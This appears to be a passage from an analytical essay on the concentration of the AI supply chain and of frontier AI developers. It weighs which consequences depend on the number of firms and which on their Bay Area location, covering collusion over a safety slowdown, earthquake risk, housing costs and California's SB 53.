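| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The leader has 57% of the market, and the concentration score of 4,174 implies that the other two have about 21% or 22% each. South Korean companies therefore have nearly four fifths of the market. Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, does 90% of it, and the firms that share the other 10% could add at most 100 points to packaging's concentration score.

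#### Akimitsu's argument

Akimitsu treats AI as the last product in a supply chain that runs from refined minerals and machines to chips, computing power and finally models. If one supplier controls an input that has no substitute, it has leverage over the producers of everything made from that input. Competition authorities watch the models and cloud services most closely. They can block a merger at home, but they cannot create a second lithography company in the Netherlands or open a refinery in China. Governments therefore turn to export controls and subsidies.

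The leverage comes from withholding the input, since raising its price achieves little. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a rise in its price passes through in that proportion:

rise in the product's cost ≈ θ × rise in the input's price

Suppose that gallium, a metal used in some chips, accounts for 0.1% of a chip's cost. If its price rose tenfold, the chip would cost only about 0.9% more, but if the supply stopped, the factory could not make the chip at any price. British cloth makers faced this problem in 1914, when the war cut off their supply of German dyes. The risk is real for gallium too, since China began requiring licences for exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

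#### How far the comparison holds

The scores for inputs and models measure somewhat different things. The low score for models, about 1,150, covers models of widely varying quality, while the inputs are defined as narrow steps. Akimitsu defends the narrow definitions by arguing that a chip maker has no substitute for these steps. But the packaging figure covers CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own method, so TSMC's lead is unsurprising. Intel and others sell their own packaging methods, though AI chip designers have used them much less.

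A customer who needs the best model also has few substitutes. Estimates of the models' HHI by revenue range from about 1,850 to 4,300, and memory's score is within that range. Gallium's score is calculated by country, so it is fairer to compare it with the models' score by country, which is above 5,000. On these figures, the argument is convincing for lithography, packaging and gallium, but unproven for memory and design software.

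Akimitsu cites estimates that one firm, Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. That figure probably leaves out chips that companies design for their own use. Google's own chips made up nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves Nvidia at most about 80%. Nvidia has well over half of the market by either measure. It is based in Santa Clara, in the Bay Area, and the US government has restricted its sales to China since 2022. AI accelerators are therefore a second strategic technology concentrated in the same region as frontier AI, and in fewer firms.

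#### TSMC

TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips, the processors with the smallest and fastest circuits. Akimitsu repeats a much-quoted figure from a 2021 report that Taiwan makes 92% of these chips. Taiwan's share is probably lower now but still far above half, because TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel have new factories.

TSMC has its head office in Hsinchu, in northern Taiwan, but its factories extend down the island's west coast to Kaohsiung, about 150 miles south. The German dye makers occupied a shorter strip, so TSMC meets the test of geographic concentration only if it is located by its head office or the whole island counts as one place.

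Governments have acted on this concentration. In 2020 the United States barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, one of its largest customers, by restricting the American equipment in TSMC's factories. In 2024 it agreed to give the company up to $6.6 billion to build factories in Arizona. Taiwan has limited how soon TSMC can take its newest processes abroad. TSMC is a private company and decides what to build, but both governments can forbid some of its choices.

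#### ASML

ASML, a company in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon, and light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. Older machines use 193-nanometre light, while ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which they produce by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up on extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

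The result does not depend on defining the market so narrowly that any invention would score 10,000 on the day it appears. ASML also earns well over half of the world's revenue from lithography machines of all kinds.

The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019 under American pressure, which has cost ASML sales. The United States has strong leverage because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego supplies the light source. ASML assembles the machines in Veldhoven, but it needs both the light source and mirrors from the German company Zeiss to finish one.

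Chip makers began mass production with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in 2019. ASML still had no competitor in December 2025, when Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that had not yet produced working chips. ASML's monopoly has therefore lasted well over the four years the test requires, and it began before ChatGPT appeared.

ASML's lithography passes all five tests. A private company controls it, subject to a state veto, as with frontier AI now, so it is a counterexample to the four-premise claim. The same machines also print the processors in ordinary phones, so the strongest objection, that lithography belongs to the same industry as AI and cannot serve as an independent precedent, is only partly right.

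ASML still differs from the frontier AI firms in its number of customers. It sells its most advanced machines to about five chip makers, while OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. Governments can track who has an extreme-ultraviolet machine because the machines are few enough to count and each is about the size of a bus.

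## What depends on the number of firms and what on their location

Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each moved its offices to a different American city but kept its staff, chips and customers. The consequences of today's concentration that remained would be those that depend on the number of firms, and the rest would depend on their location. The reverse case, in which everything stays in the Bay Area but is divided among fifty independent developers, is a useful check.

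| Claimed consequence | Five firms in five American cities | Fifty firms in the Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Customers depend on a few suppliers | No change | Weaker |
| A few boards make the main decisions | No change | Weaker |
| Developers can easily agree with one another | Little change | Much weaker |
| Governments can watch every developer | Little change | Weaker |
| Staff and ideas move quickly between rivals | Weaker | No change |
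| Staff share an outlook | Perhaps weaker | Little change |
| One earthquake can disrupt every developer | Almost disappears | No change |
| Wealth and housing costs rise in one region | Spread over five regions | Little change |
| California can regulate the developers | Little change | Depends on each firm's size |

The cities have to be American because moving a firm abroad would also change how easily the US government could control it. The Commerce Department could have stopped foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 just as easily if the company had been in Denver, but less easily if it had been in London.

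### Dependence and accountability

When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 that month, customers who needed the best model had one close substitute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A third developer with an equally good model would have helped them wherever it was based. More choice also gives customers more leverage. After Anthropic resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and signed agreements with seven other companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

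Myers West (2024), in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, argues that concentration in a few firms endangers accountability. Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. In this account, a handful of firms control the cloud services, data and labour that AI needs, and have long influenced what researchers study and which results count as progress. Because governments regulate separately, the firms can also set up their own standards bodies, which then become the centre of the industry's governance. No step in this argument depends on the firms being in one city.

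Self-regulation shows some signs of weakening. The largest developers had relaxed key safety commitments by July 2026, according to a report from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). All three failing companies trailed the leaders, so adding competitors would not necessarily raise standards.

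The opposing case is that a few developers are easier to regulate. An agency with fifty inspectors could send ten to each of five developers but only one to each of fifty. With so few developers, it could also write demanding rules without burdening small companies. The usual objection is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has replied to this criticism by saying that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down.

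The events of June 2026 suggest that large developers cannot easily resist a determined government. But the government acted on national security grounds and published little of its reasoning, so these events are weak evidence that the firms are accountable to the public.

### Agreement among rivals

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft, to share information about Chinese attempts to distil their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This exchange probably owed little to the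 firms being neighbours, because it took place in public and Hassabis had run his laboratory from London until August.

A textbook model of price-fixing shows why the number of firms matters. If n equal firms keep an agreement, each earns 1/n of the joint profit every year. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for one year and earns nothing afterwards. If a firm values next year's profit at δ times this year's, keeping the agreement pays when:

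(1/n) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With five firms, δ must be at least 0.8. With fifty, it must be at least 0.98, so even slightly impatient firms would cheat. The formula does not include the distance between the firms.

The model assumes that the other firms can later punish a firm that cheats. A developer that used a slowdown to automate its own research might get so far ahead that the others could no longer punish it. Without the threat of punishment, the problem is a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every developer might prefer a general slowdown, but each gains by not slowing down, whatever the others do.

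Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it exists partly to stop a few large firms from agreeing to compete less. Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, but Senator Josh Hawley had already ruled out an exemption. According to an article in Lawfare, uncertainty about the law is enough to discourage developers from working together on safety.

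An agreement among American firms would also be incomplete. Philstar (2026) reports that Anthropic said a real pause would need companies in several countries, most notably China, to stop together under rules everyone could verify. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot was about five months behind the frontier, so if the American developers stopped and Moonshot kept its pace, it would catch up in roughly that time.

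### Staff, ideas and a shared outlook

If the firms were in five cities, researchers would switch between them less often and their knowledge would spread more slowly. The firms might welcome that, but their staff would lose some influence over them. Someone who thinks an employer is reckless can now resign without having to move to another city, which makes a threat to leave more credible.

It is harder to show that living near one another makes researchers think alike. The best evidence is the statement Pacing the Frontier, which asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of rival laboratories had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A slightly earlier copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from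 OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere.

At least one of those 18 signatories worked at Thinking Machines, so SpaceXAI had at most 17, even though it is based in Palo Alto. Anthropic's 533 equalled about a fifth of its January workforce. These differences suggest that whether people signed depended more on their employer than on its location, though SpaceXAI's staff may also have feared Musk's reaction. The list does not record signatories' locations. A better test would compare the shares of Google DeepMind's London and California staff who signed.

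Some causes of the firms' shared outlook would remain if the firms moved elsewhere. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers everywhere read the same papers and online forums.

### One earthquake zone

The US Geological Survey's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gives a 72% probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the region before 2043. According to The Inertia, the agency recalculated in 2026 at the San Francisco Chronicle's request and got 74.1% for the next three decades. The probability rose because stress had built up over more years without a major earthquake. The most likely source is the Hayward-Rodgers Creek fault system, east and north of the bay, at 34.3% (White 2026, *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing*).

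Thirty years is a long time in AI. If the risk were the same every year, the yearly probability would be:

1 − (1 − 0.741)^(1/30) ≈ 4.4%

Over five years this comes to about 20%. The forecast covers the region from Santa Rosa to Monterey, so the risk of serious damage to any particular office is lower. The magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 killed 63 people, but it was centred about 60 miles from San Francisco and left most of the city's buildings standing.

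An earthquake in the Bay Area would mainly threaten people and offices. The region has the developers' head offices, about half of Anthropic's staff and the chip designers at Nvidia and AMD. The largest data centres are more than a thousand miles away, so an earthquake would be unlikely to destroy the trained models or shut down the services that run on them. It could stop research for weeks, or longer if many employees lost their homes. The American developers would all lose time together, so their ranking would hardly change. But if they lost a month, Moonshot could make up about a fifth of the amount by which it trailed them in August.

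Spreading the firms out would make a simultaneous disruption far less likely, but it would not in itself make any firm safer. If five distant cities each had a 4.4% yearly risk of a large earthquake nearby, the chance that at least one of them would have one would be about 20% a year. The chance that all five would have one in the same year would be about one in six million. Most American cities have a much lower risk than San Francisco, so moving the firms to other American cities would probably reduce both figures.

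### Local wealth and housing

*Every tech IPO cycle promised to spread wealth around* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic could create about 12,000 new millionaires, nearly all of them in San Francisco. If they were spread evenly across five cities, each city would have about 2,400. The richest tenth of Bay Area households already own 71% of the region's wealth, while the poorer half own 1%.

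Past booms also raised the cost of housing. Lopopolo cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco on the dot-com years, when a 10% rise in the value of local technology companies led to a 1–2% rise in Bay Area home prices over the next two years. At that rate, a doubling of company values would raise home prices by 10–20%. Yet despite the AI boom, home values adjusted for inflation remain below their 2022 peak, probably because mortgage rates have risen and the region has lost other technology jobs.

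The developers also employ few people for their size. Enrico Moretti has estimated that each new innovation job in a city creates five others. By that estimate, Anthropic's 1,300 local employees in January 2026 would account for 7,800 jobs, including their own, or about 0.2% of the Bay Area's total. The effect on ordinary residents will therefore depend less on hiring than on how shareholders use their money, which they can spend on homes without creating many jobs.

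### Whether location lets California regulate

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) begin by praising the state's lead in AI, but the definitions contain no test of where a developer has its head office, is incorporated or trains its models. Coverage depends on two thresholds:

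- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning.
- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

Frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

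A Paris company above both thresholds would count as a large frontier developer, while a San Francisco company that had trained only smaller models would not. The second case is plausible, since according to Jared Kaplan most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below the compute threshold. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above that threshold, but the act may not have required reports for most of its releases that year. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and its first review is due by 1 January 2027.

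A state needs some connection to a company before it can apply its law, but selling to people in the state is usually enough. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the producers were in other states. Like California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, though neither has the head office of a large developer. In Bores, Gounardes and colleagues' *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of all three states' laws called on developers to agree on a slower pace.

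California does have some additional power over companies based there. Its courts can hear almost any claim against a company with its head office in the state, including claims about conduct elsewhere, whereas claims against other companies must generally relate to their business in California. A Texas laboratory that used its best model only internally and sold nothing in California could argue that the state had no authority to apply its rules on internal use, but a San Francisco laboratory could not. The act also protects employees who report dangers, and state labour law generally applies to people who work in the state.

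SB 53's terms limit it more than geography does. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Federal law overrides the act, as do conflicting terms in federal contracts. The act also bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco cannot regulate how the two leading companies, located in its downtown and Mission Bay, manage that risk.

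Location matters more in a suit that four advocacy groups brought in San Francisco's state court in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI subsidiaries. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want a judge to stop the five from developing or deploying new models.

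The plaintiffs rely on a general California law against unfair business practices, not on SB 53. Because there are so few developers, they can name all the large American ones in one case. If those companies were spread across five states, a California judge could still consider their sales to Californians, but would find it harder to justify stopping research in Boston or Denver. Even if the plaintiffs won completely, the Chinese developers could continue their work.

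### The case for spreading AI to other regions

Researchers at Brookings have argued for years that the federal government should spread AI activity across more of the country. Muro and Liu (2021), in *How to prevent a winner-take-most outcome for the U.S. AI economy*, worried that early hubs would gain advantages that other places could never overcome, and urged action while the map was still fluid. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* gives three reasons:

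- Other regions know their own industries. U.S. Steel, based in Pittsburgh, worked with Google Cloud on a maintenance system for 60 haul trucks, using data from its Minnesota mines, that could cut the time for some jobs by a fifth.
- A small, similar group of developers may overlook other people's needs. In one review, 71% of the patient data used to train diagnostic models came from California, Massachusetts or New York.
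- Regions that have fallen behind could share in the growth.

The argument from industry knowledge is good, but it mainly concerns how businesses use AI. Google, for example, did not have to move its laboratory to Minnesota. The argument about perspectives is weaker for frontier models, since a developer can collect data and test models far from its offices. Brookings also cites a flawed system for predicting reoffending that came from Ohio, so distance from the coastal hubs does not guarantee against bias. Opportunity is the strongest reason to move the developers, because high-paid jobs and their local benefits go where the offices are.

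The reply, which Muro and Liu acknowledge, is that clustering makes innovation more productive. Moretti's estimate for inventors gives a rough idea of what dispersal would cost. If five cities each had a cluster one fifth the size of today's, output per researcher would be:

(1/5)^0.0676 ≈ 0.90

That is a loss of about 10%, not counting any moving costs. Someone who wants faster economic growth would see it as a reason against dispersal, though it might be a benefit to those who want frontier research to slow down. Helping farms, hospitals and factories elsewhere use AI would involve little of this loss, because the researchers could stay together.

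The existing programmes are too small to move a frontier laboratory. The National Science Foundation's AI institutes, at universities across 37 states, receive almost $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months after September 2026 average about $100 million every twelve hours. Local incentives have a mixed record. Lopopolo reports that most tax breaks meant to bring jobs to struggling neighbourhoods have failed, but that a scheme paying remote workers to move to Tulsa, Oklahoma, produced $4.31 in local benefits for each dollar spent.
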